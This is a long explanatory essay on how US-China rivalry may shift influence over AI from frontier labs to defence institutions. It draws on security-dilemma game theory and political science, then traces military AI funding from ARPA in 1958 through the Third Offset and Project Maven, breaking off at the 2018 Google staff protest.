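# Great-power rivalry and the shift of AI development toward defence institutions

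## What a shift toward defence institutions means, and why rivalry might cause it

Great-power rivalry is the long contest between the strongest states for military, economic and political advantage. In artificial intelligence the main rivals are the United States and China, and both governments treat AI as a source of military power. But private companies build most of the advanced systems, sell them largely to civilian customers and write their own rules about what those customers may do. Rivalry could shift influence over AI from these companies, and from the civilian agencies that deal with them, to the armed forces and intelligence agencies. Political scientists have debated the broader question of how lasting military danger affects the balance between soldiers and civilians since the 1940s.

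Defence institutions are armed forces, defence ministries, intelligence services and the agencies that buy and fund technology for them. The largest is the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon), which since September 2025 has also called itself the Department of War. Frontier labs are companies that train the most capable general AI models. They include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in the West and DeepSeek in China.

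A defence institution has influence over a lab when it can shape what the lab builds or permits, and control when it can decide these matters over the lab's objection. A ministry that offers a lab a lucrative contract for a new model has influence, because the lab can decline. If the ministry can order the lab to hand the model over, it has control. An outsider can hardly tell which one an institution has until the lab refuses a request and the outcome becomes clear.

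### Six channels

Influence can travel by at least six routes. The examples in the table are simple illustrations.

| Channel | Example | What would count as a shift |
|---|---|---|
| Money | A defence ministry pays a lab to build a model for intelligence analysts | Defence customers supply a larger share of the lab's income, or of all spending on AI research |
| Computing power | An army leases a lab the land for a data centre and keeps first call on some of the machines | Labs come to depend on defence institutions for chips, electricity or sites |
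| Contract terms | The Pentagon asks for an "any lawful use" clause, which lets it use a model for anything the law permits, without further limits set by the supplier | A lab's own limits disappear from the contract it signs |
| Legal compulsion | A government orders a company to fill military orders before civilian ones | The government overrides a refusal |
| Secrecy | Only staff with security clearances may work on a model that runs on a classified network | More of a lab's work passes out of sight of the public, most legislators and the lab's own uncleared staff |
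| Posts in oversight and staffing | A government chooses which agency will test new models before release | The job moves from a civilian agency to a defence one |

A lab's total military income can mislead as a measure of this shift. Suppose a lab earns $1 billion in one year, $100 million of it from the Pentagon, and $10 billion the next, with $200 million from the Pentagon. Its military income has doubled, but the Pentagon's share of its revenue has fallen from 10 per cent to 2, so in financial terms the lab has become more civilian. It may still have given up its say over how the armed forces use its models, so the channels can move in opposite directions in the same year.

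Contract terms are hard to classify as either influence or control, because the lab signs freely but the Pentagon can later choose uses that the lab dislikes. The US government can also compel a lab without giving it an order, for example by designating it a supply-chain risk. This designation is a finding that a supplier's product endangers national security, and it allows agencies to exclude the product from their own and their contractors' work. The power figures in the Pentagon's 2026 dispute with Anthropic. Appointments are also ambiguous, since a general who joins a lab's board may represent the military's wishes to the company or lobby old colleagues on the company's behalf.

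### The security dilemma as a game

Two governments that would both prefer civilian AI can still end up with military AI. Herz (1950), in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma*, described the general problem. Groups that live side by side with no authority above them gather power to protect themselves from attack. Their neighbours then feel less safe and prepare for the worst, which gives everyone another reason to gather power. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, contrasted this with life inside a country, where people can put bars on their windows without alarming their neighbours. States have few such harmless ways to protect themselves. Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but that navy could also raid any coast and cut off any colony, whatever the British government intended.

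Jervis borrowed the Stag Hunt from Rousseau. If all the hunters stay at their posts, they catch a stag and eat well, but if one runs off after a rabbit, the others get nothing. In the AI version, each of two states either leaves the technology to civilian firms or brings it under defence institutions. In the table below, the first number in each pair is state A's payoff and the second is state B's. The numbers are illustrative, but their ranking is the one Jervis gives for the Stag Hunt.

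| | B leaves AI to civilian firms | B brings AI under defence |
|---|---|---|
| **A leaves AI to civilian firms** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A brings AI under defence** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Both states do best when both hold back, yet holding back is a gamble. Let *p* be the chance, in A's estimate, that B will leave AI to civilian firms. A can then expect:

- from staying civilian: 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 3*p*
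- from militarising: 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*

A does better by militarising when 2 + *p* is greater than 1 + 3*p*, that is, when *p* is below one half. If A puts the chance of B's restraint at 60 per cent, staying civilian is worth 2.8 and militarising 2.6. At 40 per cent, staying civilian is worth 2.2 and militarising 2.4, so A militarises. This much doubt is enough to make either government militarise, although neither wants to attack the other or even to get ahead. Once both have militarised, neither gains by going back alone.

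The threshold of one half depends on the payoffs in the table. If being the only civilian state would be a disaster, worth −2 instead of 1, A has to be more than 80 per cent sure that B will hold back before it does so itself. Jervis thought this fear of being exploited was the strongest force behind the dilemma. If the reward for joint restraint is instead raised from 4 to 6, with every other payoff as in the table, A only has to be more than 25 per cent sure.

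Swapping the 4 and the 3 does more damage to the prospects for restraint, because a state then does best by militarising alone, and militarising beats restraint by exactly one point at every value of *p*. This is the Prisoner's Dilemma, and in a single round no amount of trust will help. An official who believes that military AI will give a decisive lead to whoever gets it first is in effect playing this version. Jervis argued that repetition improves the odds of cooperation, particularly if the two sides can inspect each other or break one large bargain into small steps, so that a single betrayal does little harm.

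Officials can also fail to consider the best outcome. Jervis cites a British army memorandum of 1903 on railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. The memorandum compared three cases (Britain builds alone, Russia builds alone, both build) and recommended building, but it did not mention the case in which neither side built.

The game treats each government as a single decision-maker, with no agencies or companies that stand to gain from a particular choice. It also assumes that AI gives a government a greater advantage under defence control than in civilian hands. Both simplifications have prompted a large literature.

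### Lasswell's garrison state and Friedberg's reply

Writing during the Second World War, Lasswell (1941) suggested in *The Garrison State* that the world was moving toward societies in which the soldier, his "specialist on violence", would displace the businessman as the most powerful figure. He considered this probable but not inevitable. These rulers would differ considerably from traditional officers. Because modern war depends on factories and public morale, they would master administration and public relations, and they would judge every social change by what it added to fighting strength. They would also have their own reasons to preserve this arrangement, including a professional interest in new weapons and a need for war scares to persuade the public to go without consumer goods.

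Two of Lasswell's distinctions are useful for AI. He distinguished a garrison state from the enormous scope that great powers had often given their armed forces in emergencies, which was neither permanent nor generally accepted. He also distinguished authority, meaning who is formally expected to decide, from control, meaning who actually decides. A law that lets a defence ministry commandeer a model gives the ministry authority, but it may go unused for decades. It begins to matter when an official uses it, or when a lab changes its conduct for fear that one will.

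The United States then spent more than forty years in armed rivalry with the Soviet Union, under conditions close to ideal for the garrison state Lasswell described. Friedberg (2000), in *In the Shadow of the Garrison State*, asked why the country had not become one. He studied how the federal government raised money and manpower, produced arms, paid for military research and supported the industries behind them between 1945 and about 1961. In each area he looked for options that had serious backing at the time but were rejected. The main ones would all have demanded more of society and built a stronger central state. Friedberg attributes their rejection to American anti-statism, by which he means both a constitution that divides power between president and Congress and a sincere belief, common even at the top of government, that the state's power needs limits.

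Friedberg accepts that the American state was bigger and stronger in 1950 than in 1930, but argues that it grew far less than the danger could have justified, and less than many influential people then thought necessary. This is harder to prove than a budget figure because it concerns what could have happened but didn't. The political scientist Stephen Krasner had offered a simpler explanation, that nuclear weapons let even a weak government field a formidable force. Friedberg answers that more demanding strategies had powerful supporters in the nuclear age too, and that the Soviet Union had the same weapons but built a very different kind of state. His answer is a strong argument against the idea that technology dictated the result, but weaker evidence that anti-statism was the cause, since the two countries differed in so many other ways.

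Lasswell studied the rank of soldiers relative to businessmen, while Friedberg studied the reach of the state into society. A government can leave its AI companies in private hands, as an anti-statist would wish, and still let military funding and secrecy shape what they build. If domestic institutions matter as much as Friedberg argues, the same rivalry should also produce different arrangements in the United States and China. China's policy of military-civil fusion is meant to join civilian and military research, industry and procurement.

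### Ding on civilian diffusion

Whether a state becomes stronger by bringing AI under defence is a separate question. *Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) argues that some technologies strengthen a state mainly through its civilian sector. These are general-purpose technologies, such as the steam engine, electricity and the computer, which keep improving, find uses almost everywhere and deliver their full benefits only as other technologies change around them. The category is narrower than dual-use technology, which covers anything with both civilian and military uses. Nuclear fission is dual-use, but a state can keep a strong nuclear arsenal without a strong civilian nuclear industry. With a general-purpose technology, the paper argues, armed forces have to draw on civilian talent, factories and infrastructure, and those with the best civilian base gain the most.

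Electricity is their test case. Armies and navies used it for searchlights, telegraphs, gun-firing and, later, radio jamming. Many of these uses were modest improvements, but together they changed how wars were fought. Electric power also raised the output of the factories that made the weapons. These changes came slowly. The first industrial dynamos date from the 1870s, but the full effect on manufacturing productivity arrived only in the 1920s, after owners had rearranged their plants around electric motors.

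Russia pioneered electronic countermeasures, a military use of electricity, and its forces used them in combat in 1904. But Russian output of electricity per head did not reach Britain's 1910 level until 1930, and Ding and Dafoe attribute the Russian military's failure to take full advantage of electricity to this weak base. By contrast, around half of the British battle fleet could fire its guns from a central director by 1914. Ding and Dafoe also compare the two countries' adoption of the submarine, a weapon of the same period with few non-military uses, to check that Russia was not simply behind in everything.

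Other scholars have drawn nearly the opposite lesson from civilian leadership. Daniel Drezner argues that general-purpose technologies spread quickly from leaders to laggards, and Michael Horowitz has raised the possibility that commercial AI will narrow military gaps in this way. Ding and Dafoe reply that an army that has acquired a dynamo is still far from electrified. They accept that military funding has helped start some general-purpose technologies. The US Army Signal Corps, for instance, played a large part in developing the transistor, whereas steam and electricity had commercial beginnings.

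In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Ding extended the argument to economic power and to the contest between the United States and China. He held that such contests depend more on how fast a country spreads a technology through its whole economy than on who invents it. Japan led in consumer electronics in the 1980s, but computers spread more widely through American business, and the United States kept its economic lead. Ding judged the United States better placed than China in AI because it was better able to spread people with the relevant skills across its economy.

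Ding's reviewers accepted much of this but doubted its usefulness. In the roundtable *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, Drezner, Wei and colleagues (2025) asked how anyone could recognise a general-purpose technology in advance, and what politicians should do about benefits that are decades away. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen also asked whether wars themselves prepare the way for diffusion, and whether AI is a special case because it replaces workers so quickly. The last doubt seems the most serious for military affairs. If AI spreads in years where electricity took decades, an early military lead is worth much more than the precedent of electricity suggests.

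If Ding is right, though, the payoffs in the two-state game need revising. A government that puts AI under defence may slow its civilian spread and end up weaker, and a rival that stays civilian has less to fear. If the lone civilian state's payoff rises from 1 to anything above 2, restraint becomes the better choice whatever the other side does. Governments may still choose otherwise. In his reply to Drezner and colleagues, Ding argues that wide diffusion is politically difficult because its benefits go to scattered groups, while backing one key industry benefits a smaller and more concentrated set of winners.

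### Four possible causes

In a security dilemma, states militarise in response to foreign threats. If such threats drive the shift, each state's moves should follow the other's moves, or reports of them, and both should militarise in roughly the same years. Pressure to militarise should ease when trust improves, for example after an agreement that both sides can verify. One would also expect governments to protect whatever adds to national strength, including a healthy civilian industry if they accept Ding's argument.

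AI brings defence agencies budgets, staff and standing, so they have reasons to want it that have little to do with any rival. Lasswell saw such motives in his military elite, and Jervis remarked that restraint becomes especially hard when a military-industrial complex makes arms attractive in themselves. If militarising earns one extra point in the game, for what it brings to the agencies that advise the government, state A militarises unless it is certain that B will show restraint. If bureaucratic interest drives the shift, money and posts should stay where they are after a threat recedes. Agencies should also compete for the same task and warn more urgently when budgets are due.

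Companies may instead drive the shift themselves. Training frontier models is expensive, and a lab that wants contracts, lighter regulation or the government's goodwill has good reason to accommodate it. Such a lab would loosen its usage policy (its rules on what customers may do with its models) before any official insisted, and would cite the foreign rival when lobbying. The labs that most need revenue or favour should be the most accommodating. Company interest explains influence much better than it explains control, because the government doesn't need to compel a firm that already wants the work.

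Armed forces may also want AI simply because it is useful to them, much as navies adopted electric firing because it made their guns fire faster and more accurately. In that case, adoption would follow technical advances more closely than diplomatic crises, and countries with no great-power rival would adopt AI too. Adoption should be concentrated in tasks where the benefit is clear, such as logistics or the analysis of intercepted messages, and should give a ministry little reason to interfere with a lab's civilian business.

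A large defence contract by itself is consistent with all four causes. The causes also reinforce one another. A model that proves useful to one army becomes more alarming in the hands of another, and that alarm helps agencies seeking budgets and companies seeking sales. Knowing the dates and who asked first helps to separate the causes. The most informative cases are those where one cause disappears while the others remain, such as when tension with the rival falls but the defence budget for AI keeps rising, or when a lab refuses a contract and the government has to decide whether to force it.

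## Defence money builds AI research, then civilian industry overtakes it, 1958 to 2014

Artificial intelligence began with civilian money. In 1956 John McCarthy, a mathematician at Dartmouth College, held the summer workshop that launched the field, with $7,500 from the Rockefeller Foundation and help from researchers at IBM and Bell Laboratories. Military funding soon followed, according to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999). Through its think tank RAND, the Air Force paid for the Logic Theorist, which proved theorems in formal logic and which many regard as the first successful AI program. IBM, meanwhile, lost interest, and around 1960 an internal report argued strongly against broad support for AI.

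President Eisenhower created the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), whose funding made AI a large field, a few months after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957. Many Americans blamed squabbling between their armed services for the failure to launch a satellite first. According to *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), ARPA's early task was partly to restrain the services, at a time when the Army was proposing a base on the Moon. ARPA's second director was an Army general, but all his successors were civilians. Congress renamed the agency DARPA, with a D for "Defense", in 1972.

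### Large grants and loose direction

In 1962 ARPA opened its Information Processing Techniques Office under the psychologist J.C.R. Licklider. He justified AI to the Pentagon as the key to better command-and-control systems, but he defined it so broadly that researchers could work on almost anything, from language to theorem proving. Most of the money went to MIT, Stanford and the university that became Carnegie Mellon. Project MAC, an MIT project on sharing one computer among many users, spent about a third of its annual $2.3 million on AI, with few specific objectives. ARPA also supplied its chosen laboratories with mainframe computers.

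Allen Newell, one of the Logic Theorist's creators, recalled that his group at Carnegie Mellon told ARPA only in general terms what it planned, and that once the money arrived, "we did what we thought was right with it." The officials who approved the grants at ARPA's Information Processing Techniques Office (IPTO) often came from the same few laboratories. "The guys who ran IPTO were ourselves," Newell claimed. Licklider helped a former MIT colleague develop the proposal for Project MAC, apparently reviewed it alone, and later returned to MIT to run the project. Roland and Shiman found few complaints of favouritism, but the arrangement gave university researchers a good deal of influence inside a defence agency.

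ARPA greatly influenced the growth of the field by deciding which universities could work on AI at scale, and so where most of the next generation trained. It had less control over what they studied, as its work on speech recognition shows. In 1971 the agency committed $3 million a year for five years to developing systems that could understand continuous speech with a vocabulary of 1,000 words. A Carnegie Mellon program called HARPY came closest to the goals and may have exceeded them. But nobody had settled the details of the tests in advance, the agency's managers disagreed about the results, and the agency dropped the planned five-year follow-on.

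IBM continued its speech research anyway. Two Carnegie Mellon students from the programme, James and Janet Baker, joined IBM and then founded their own company, Dragon Systems, in 1982. They had relied on statistics about which words tend to follow one another, an approach well outside the mainstream of AI at the time. Later DARPA contracts helped them release a dictation program in 1997 that could recognise 23,000 words. DARPA could therefore control its own funding for the idea, but not whether others pursued it.

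### The Mansfield Amendment

The loose arrangement depended on Congress asking few questions, and during the Vietnam War Congress began to ask more. Scientists were organising against colleagues who worked for the Pentagon. *Resurgent Militarism in Academia*, an account by Science for the People, one of the protest groups, links that campaign to the law that followed. In November 1969 Congress passed an amendment by Senator Mike Mansfield that limited the Pentagon to basic research of "direct and apparent" use to a specific military function. Congress repealed it the following year, but the Pentagon had already changed its own rules and kept them.

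Mansfield's amendment was meant to reduce military influence over science, but in AI it probably increased it, because officials now had to justify each grant by its military use. The National Research Council found that AI funding for the three leading universities hardly fell, but that researchers had to produce more interim reports and tangible results. Larry Roberts, who ran the computing office at the time, recalled that its AI requests to Congress emphasised possible impact over theory. George Heilmeier, DARPA's director from 1975 to 1977, demanded milestones and measures of success from every project. The computing office spent about 60 per cent of its money on basic research and 40 per cent on applied work at the start of the 1970s, and roughly the reverse by the end of the decade.

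Military funding of university science as a whole fell much more. Gross, Sampat and Zhang (2026) found in *Retreating from Science* that it dropped by nearly two-thirds by the mid-1970s and never fully recovered. Young scientists who had Pentagon money in 1970 were more likely than their peers to leave universities, and many went into industry. Fewer new PhDs joined defence companies too, so the cuts eventually deprived the armed forces of some of their own expertise. The retreat had more to do with American politics than with easing relations with Moscow, as the Soviet Union remained a formidable military rival. This fits Friedberg's view that domestic resistance limited what the government could demand of society during the Cold War.

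### The Strategic Computing Initiative

In October 1981 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry announced a ten-year project to build a "Fifth Generation" of computers with human-like intelligence. Robert Kahn, who now ran DARPA's computing office, was already looking for more money. He had made a growing budget a condition of taking the job in 1979, and he believed advances in chips, computer design and AI were ready to exploit. DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, did not see the Japanese project as a major threat, but he recognised that it would help win money from Congress.

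In his first draft, from September 1982, Kahn asked for $648 million to $730 million over six years to keep ahead of Japan. In his May 1983 draft, he replaced Japan with the Soviet Union as the rival but kept the same three fields of research.

Cooper also wanted military products he could describe to politicians. Kahn resisted because he thought nobody could predict what basic research would yield. Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management* attributes much of Cooper's success in Washington to his willingness to name applications anyway. The final plan, DARPA's *Strategic Computing*, appeared in October 1983 and included one application for each of the three main services.

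| Application | Service | Goal in 1983 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous land vehicle | Army | Cross 50 km of open country at up to 60 km/h, scout a target and report back | Followed roads on a test site at up to about 20 km/h by 1987, and crossed open ground only slowly and over short distances |
| Pilot's associate | Air Force | Help a fighter pilot in real time with aircraft systems, navigation and tactics | Ran in flight simulators but did not enter service in fighters |
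| Battle management | Navy | Estimate enemy forces, simulate possible strikes and draft an operations plan | Gave the Pacific Fleet software that helped its staff reassign ships, a much narrower job |

The land vehicle shows how far the programme's goals were from existing technology. It needed an expert system, a program that imitates a specialist by applying many if-then rules. DARPA's planners estimated that this system would need about 6,500 rules and have to apply 7,000 a second, while existing systems had about 2,000 rules and applied 50 to 100 a second. The vehicle also needed a computer for vision that was at least 250 times faster than the ordinary machines of the day, yet small enough to carry on board. Engineers had to start designing the vehicle before any of this existed, so they could either wait for breakthroughs that might not come or build with existing technology and fail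 to meet the programme's purpose.

Some of the work later proved useful. A Carnegie Mellon group that had worked on computer vision for DARPA built its own self-driving vans, and in 1995 one of them steered itself for most of a trip across the United States. DARPA also paid for DART, a program that planners used to schedule the movement of troops and supplies for the Gulf War of 1990 and 1991. A former DARPA director reportedly judged that DART alone had justified everything the agency had ever spent on AI. The National Research Council heard this second-hand from an association of AI researchers, who had an interest in repeating it.

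Strategic Computing cost about $1 billion between 1983 and 1993, on top of DARPA's other computing research. Its effect on federal funding is clearest in the years when the program was growing. The table shows the National Research Council's figures, which cover only government money, and a combined share calculated from them.

| Federal AI research | 1984 | Pentagon share | 1988 | Pentagon share |
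|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $44 million | 73% | $86 million | 59% |
| Applied | $62 million | 92% | $188 million | 95% |
| Total | $106 million | 84% | $274 million | 84% |

Federal spending on AI more than doubled, but the Pentagon's already dominant share of it did not change. Civilian agencies took on more of the basic research, while the Pentagon put most of its new money into applications.

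DARPA wound the programme down for several reasons. A deficit-reduction law of 1985 disrupted its budget, and contractors struggled to meet their milestones. Expert systems turned out to be brittle, in McCarthy's word, because a small change in knowledge or practice could make them useless. Jack Schwartz, a mathematician who took over DARPA's computing work in 1987, doubted that expert systems would lead to real intelligence and cut AI funding sharply. His successors moved the stronger parts of the programme, especially the fast parallel computers, into a wider federal effort in high-performance computing, whose goals included scientific problems such as weather modelling. *ARPA and SCI*, a review essay on Roland and Shiman's book, suggests that many of the original aims were premature. Japan's Fifth Generation project also ended in the early 1990s, without producing the intelligent machines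 whose prospect had caused alarm.

### What drove the spending

Fear of a rival explains ARPA's creation well, since the agency was founded months after Sputnik's launch. It explains Strategic Computing less well. Japan was an ally and a commercial competitor, and Cooper was not especially worried about its project. The Soviet Union mattered indirectly, because President Reagan's military build-up made it easier to win support for large new programmes.

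The drafts point toward bureaucratic interest. Kahn wanted a larger budget before the Japanese announcement, and he could change the rival without changing the research. But *Computer technology*, another review of the book, in Issues in Science and Technology, points out that Roland and Shiman focus more on individuals than on institutions or policies. That focus may make two officials' ambitions look more decisive than they were. The agency also failed to keep what it had won. It was cutting AI funding before the Cold War ended, when it could still have cited a Soviet threat to protect its budget.

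When Cooper and Kahn toured the country to test the idea of Strategic Computing, they found university researchers enthusiastic but companies reluctant. Several computer firms preferred to respond to Japan through their own research consortium, partly to avoid the bureaucracy that came with government money. Industry still received about 60 per cent of the programme's funds. But more than 20 of the 30 main contractors in software and AI were established defence firms, so the money did little to bring the commercial computer industry under military influence.

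Licklider originally argued that AI research would be useful to the armed forces, but for most of this period that remained a hope. Commanders were not asking for working AI because little of it existed. The Pentagon did seek out civilian technology that worked well, such as chips.

### From spin-off to spin-on

Spin-off is when military technology passes to civilian use, as speech recognition did through Dragon. Spin-on is the reverse, when armed forces adopt technology that civilian industry has developed. American defence technology mainly followed the spin-off pattern in the early Cold War, but by 2014 the Pentagon depended heavily on spin-on in computing.

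The change began long before the Soviet collapse. According to Roland and Shiman, the federal government paid for about two-thirds of computer-related research in the United States in the 1950s, half in 1965, a quarter in 1975 and 15 per cent in 1979. Government agencies owned more than half of the computers in use in the country during the 1950s, but only 5 per cent by 1975. In 1979 the Pentagon started a six-year, $320.5 million programme to improve military chips, because commercial ones had overtaken them. An executive at Westinghouse, one of the contractors, said that no American weapon then had electronics as advanced as those in video games.

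The National Research Council notes that federal money still paid for the great majority of university research in computing. This was the research least likely to earn a company a quick return. Defence agencies therefore lost influence over new ideas more slowly than a falling share of total spending suggests.

Across all fields, defence programmes funded roughly half of American research and development in 1960, and business funded about a third. Business overtook the federal government as a whole around 1980. By 2014 companies were spending more than $300 billion a year on research and development, about two-thirds of the national total, compared with around $70 billion for defence. Defence spending on research had also grown in cash terms since 1960, but by far less than business spending.

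The end of the Cold War sped up the change. Defence research spending fell by roughly a quarter in real terms from its peak in the late 1980s. DARPA's information sciences budget, which included basic AI research, dropped from $35 million to $22 million a year between 1991 and 1996. In 1994 Defense Secretary William Perry told the armed services to buy to commercial standards instead of military specifications where they could. Commercial interest in AI was rising at the same time. The United States awarded about 100 AI-related patents in 1985 and more than 900 in 1996, although looser rules on patenting algorithms account for part of the increase. Private firms held the vast majority, led by IBM, Hitachi and Motorola.

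Civilian success did not always depend on large budgets. Bowen points out in *Billion-buck voyage into unknown* that Tim Berners-Lee developed the World Wide Web with almost no financial support while DARPA was spending heavily on AI. The comparison is a little unfair to DARPA, because the web ran on the internet, which had grown out of the agency's ARPANET. Kahn and the computer scientist Vinton Cerf had worked out the internet's basic rules for passing data between networks in the 1970s.

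In AI, too, defence research continued to produce civilian spin-offs. Apple bought Siri in 2010 from a company that grew out of a DARPA-funded project on digital assistants. Google's self-driving car project, begun in 2009, recruited from the teams that had competed in DARPA's robot races. In both cases, a civilian company then took over the technology and paid for its further development.

Neural networks, the technique behind modern AI, owed still less to the Pentagon's priorities. These programs learn from examples instead of following written rules. Geoffrey Hinton, a leading researcher in the field, left Carnegie Mellon for Canada in 1987, partly because he did not want military money. In 2012 he and two students at the University of Toronto used two graphics cards made for video games to train a network that recognised objects in photographs far more accurately than its competitors.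 Google hired all three the next year, and in 2014 it bought DeepMind, a London company that was teaching neural networks to play Atari games. In 2017 the Pentagon went to Google for software to sort through drone footage for Project Maven.

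## The Pentagon turns to commercial AI and meets refusal, 2014 to 2021

Google's deal with the Pentagon grew out of a plan by Robert Work, who became deputy defense secretary in 2014. Work believed that China and Russia had nearly caught up with the United States in precision weapons, and that AI could restore the American lead. His plan depended on civilian companies because they now made the best AI, but most of them had little need for military customers and could turn the Pentagon down.

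### The Third Offset

Work called his plan the Third Offset. In Pentagon usage, an offset is a technical advantage that makes up for an enemy's strength elsewhere, usually in numbers. The United States had relied on nuclear weapons to offset the larger Soviet army in the 1950s, and on stealth aircraft and precision-guided weapons from the mid-1970s. According to *A History of the Third Offset, 2014–2018* (Gentile, Shurkin and colleagues, 2021), Work took the idea from a YouTube video of a talk by Paul Kaminski, who had helped to develop stealth. A former aide told Manea (2025) that the name was meant to recall the last time the Pentagon had rallied against a specific adversary. The Soviet Union never invaded Western Europe, so neither earlier offset was tested against it, which makes the precedent weaker than it sounds.

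In *An Interview with Robert O. Work* (Eliason, 2017), Work described three problems. Most American forces were based at home and would arrive late to a war in Asia or Europe. China and Russia could now find targets and fire guided weapons at them from as far away as the United States could. Both had also spent heavily on jamming, hacking and anti-satellite weapons, which could break the links between American sensors and commanders.

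Work's remedy was to put AI into those links, so that commanders could understand a battle and act faster than the enemy. He wanted people and machines to work together. As one example, he cited a 2005 chess tournament in which two amateurs with three ordinary computers beat grandmasters and supercomputers, according to the transcript of the Department of Defense's *Reagan Defense Forum*. A panel of the Pentagon's science advisers had told him that AI was at a turning point, though its members admitted that "we can't prove it." He did not expect a lead to last 40 years, because rivals would copy whatever worked.

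Rivalry was clearly the main argument for the plan, but many officials took a long time to accept it. According to Work and others, the White House would not describe China as a potential adversary until the end of the Obama administration. The armed services also resisted because they feared that spending on new technology would leave them with fewer brigades, ships and squadrons, so the plan was not simply an attempt by the military bureaucracy to enlarge itself. General Paul Selva, then the second most senior officer in the armed forces, thought the Islamic State had helped change minds by showing what a weak enemy could do with cheap drones.

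By 2018 the Pentagon's official strategy had adopted many of Work's ideas. Gentile and colleagues count this as a success, but they rely heavily on interviews with Work and his circle. They also report what American planners believed about Chinese and Russian progress without checking it against intelligence assessments.

### New routes to Silicon Valley

Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel launched the Defense Innovation Initiative in November 2014. He conceded that the Pentagon could no longer "spur or control" new technologies as it once had, according to AIP's *Defense Secretary Hagel Launches Defense Innovative Initiative* (2014).

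His successor, Ashton Carter, opened the Defense Innovation Unit Experimental in Silicon Valley in 2015. The unit, which dropped "Experimental" from its name in 2018, was modelled on In-Q-Tel, a venture fund that the CIA set up in 1999. In-Q-Tel takes a stake in the companies it backs, which puts some founders off, so the new unit offered contracts instead. It also offered quicker patent reviews for urgent security technologies, introductions to large defence firms and access to military test ranges.

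The unit struggled until 2016, when Carter replaced its director with Raj Shah, who came from a cybersecurity company, and gave him a budget and more freedom. Shah took on a project only if part of the military would help pay for it. The unit might put in $1 million, for example, and one of the services $2 million. If nobody could find the money, Shah concluded that the need was not a real priority.

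Carter also created the Defense Innovation Board, which the Congressional Research Service (2017) describes as a group of private-sector leaders who would advise the defense secretary. Its chairman, Eric Schmidt, was also executive chairman of Alphabet, Google's parent company. The board gave technology executives a say in military planning, so companies could influence the Pentagon as well as be influenced by it.

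The Pentagon set up the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center in June 2018 to spread AI through the armed services. Its first director, Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, had overseen Project Maven. *The Department of Defense Posture for Artificial Intelligence* (Tarraf, 2020), a RAND study that Congress had asked for, concluded that the Pentagon had not given the center the authority or resources it needed. Commanders and services still controlled most of their own AI projects.

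### How an "other transaction" works

Shah's unit bought technology mainly through "other transaction" agreements, which are exempt from most of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's main rulebook for purchasing. Congress first gave NASA the power to use these agreements in 1958 and extended it to DARPA in 1989. The unit's contribution was to combine them with a short, open competition.

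| | Ordinary defence contract | "Other transaction" through the unit |
|---|---|---|
| Request | A detailed list of requirements | A short description of a military problem on the unit's website |
| Bid | A full proposal at the start, often with detailed cost data | A brief proposal, then a pitch, then a full proposal from the companies the unit invites |
| Time to award | Many months, and often more than a year for large contracts | About 60 to 90 days |
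| Accounting and intellectual property | Standard federal clauses, with limited room for negotiation | Largely open to negotiation |
| After a successful prototype | Usually another competition for the production contract | The Pentagon can award production to the same company without one |

A start-up may run out of money while it waits a year for an answer. A company new to government work is also unlikely to have the accounting systems that federal rules can require, and if its main asset is its software, it will want to limit the Pentagon's rights to the code. Even under the Defense Innovation Unit's quicker process, the government will not normally pay companies to prepare a full proposal, according to the unit's solicitation documents.

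DIUx's first results were quick but small. ExecutiveGov's *DIUx Obligates $100M to Fund Pilot Programs* puts the first 45 projects at about $100 million in total, or a little over $2 million each. After three years, DIUx had awarded 67 contracts, mostly to companies that did not usually work for the government, according to ExecutiveGov's *Col. David Robinson*.

Some prototypes later led to much larger orders. NCMA's *Insights From an Immersive Commercial Acquisition Program Fellow* credits the unit with helping to deliver 52 technologies to military programmes since 2016. Their prototypes cost $204.8 million and led to $4.9 billion in production contracts. These figures cover only the successes. GAO's *Defense Innovation Unit* (2025) counts 450 prototype awards between fiscal years 2016 and 2023, and reports that Pentagon leaders still thought the department was adopting commercial technology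 too slowly and on too small a scale.

### Project Maven

Work set up Project Maven in April 2017 because the military's drones, about 1,100 of them, recorded far more video than analysts could watch. In his founding memo, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017), Work asked for software to detect objects in the footage, classify them and alert an analyst.

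Maven's staff first had to collect and label images by hand so neural networks could learn from them. They then planned to train the software and add it to existing military systems in 90-day cycles. Colonel Drew Cukor, who led the team, began with 38 classes of object and hoped one analyst would eventually do the work of two or three. He said AI would not be selecting targets "any time soon."

Cukor also said that the Pentagon could build such a system only with commercial partners. In the Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year's End*, he says that the United States is in an "AI arms race", but his example is the competition between the five biggest internet companies. The military first used the software against the Islamic State, which was not a great power. Work's memo did cite "increasingly capable adversaries and competitors", so rivalry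 helped to justify the project, but the Pentagon also had an immediate practical reason to want it that did not depend on China's actions.

The team had only six members at first, but it moved faster than most defence programmes. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reported early on that the team's software was in use against the Islamic State and that military intelligence users praised it.

Google signed an 18-month contract in September 2017. It worked through ECS Federal, a Virginia contractor, which helped keep Google's role out of public view. The deal was part of a push by Diane Greene, the head of Google's cloud business, to sell cloud computing to the government, as Fortune's *Google Won't Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018) explains.

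Greene later told staff that the contract was worth "only" $9 million. Internal emails that The Intercept (2018) obtained show that Google's sales staff expected income to start at $15 million and eventually reach $250 million a year. Google also said it was supplying only open-source software, which the military could have used without its help, according to Silicon Republic's *Google staff resign in protest of continuing military collaboration*. If so, Google's withdrawal would deprive the Pentagon of expert help but not of the software.

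### The staff protest

News of the Maven contract spread inside Google in February 2018, and Gizmodo and The Intercept reported it in March. In April employees sent an open letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, arguing that "Google should not be in the business of war." They asked him to cancel Maven and publish a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology, according to the Software Ethics Casebook.

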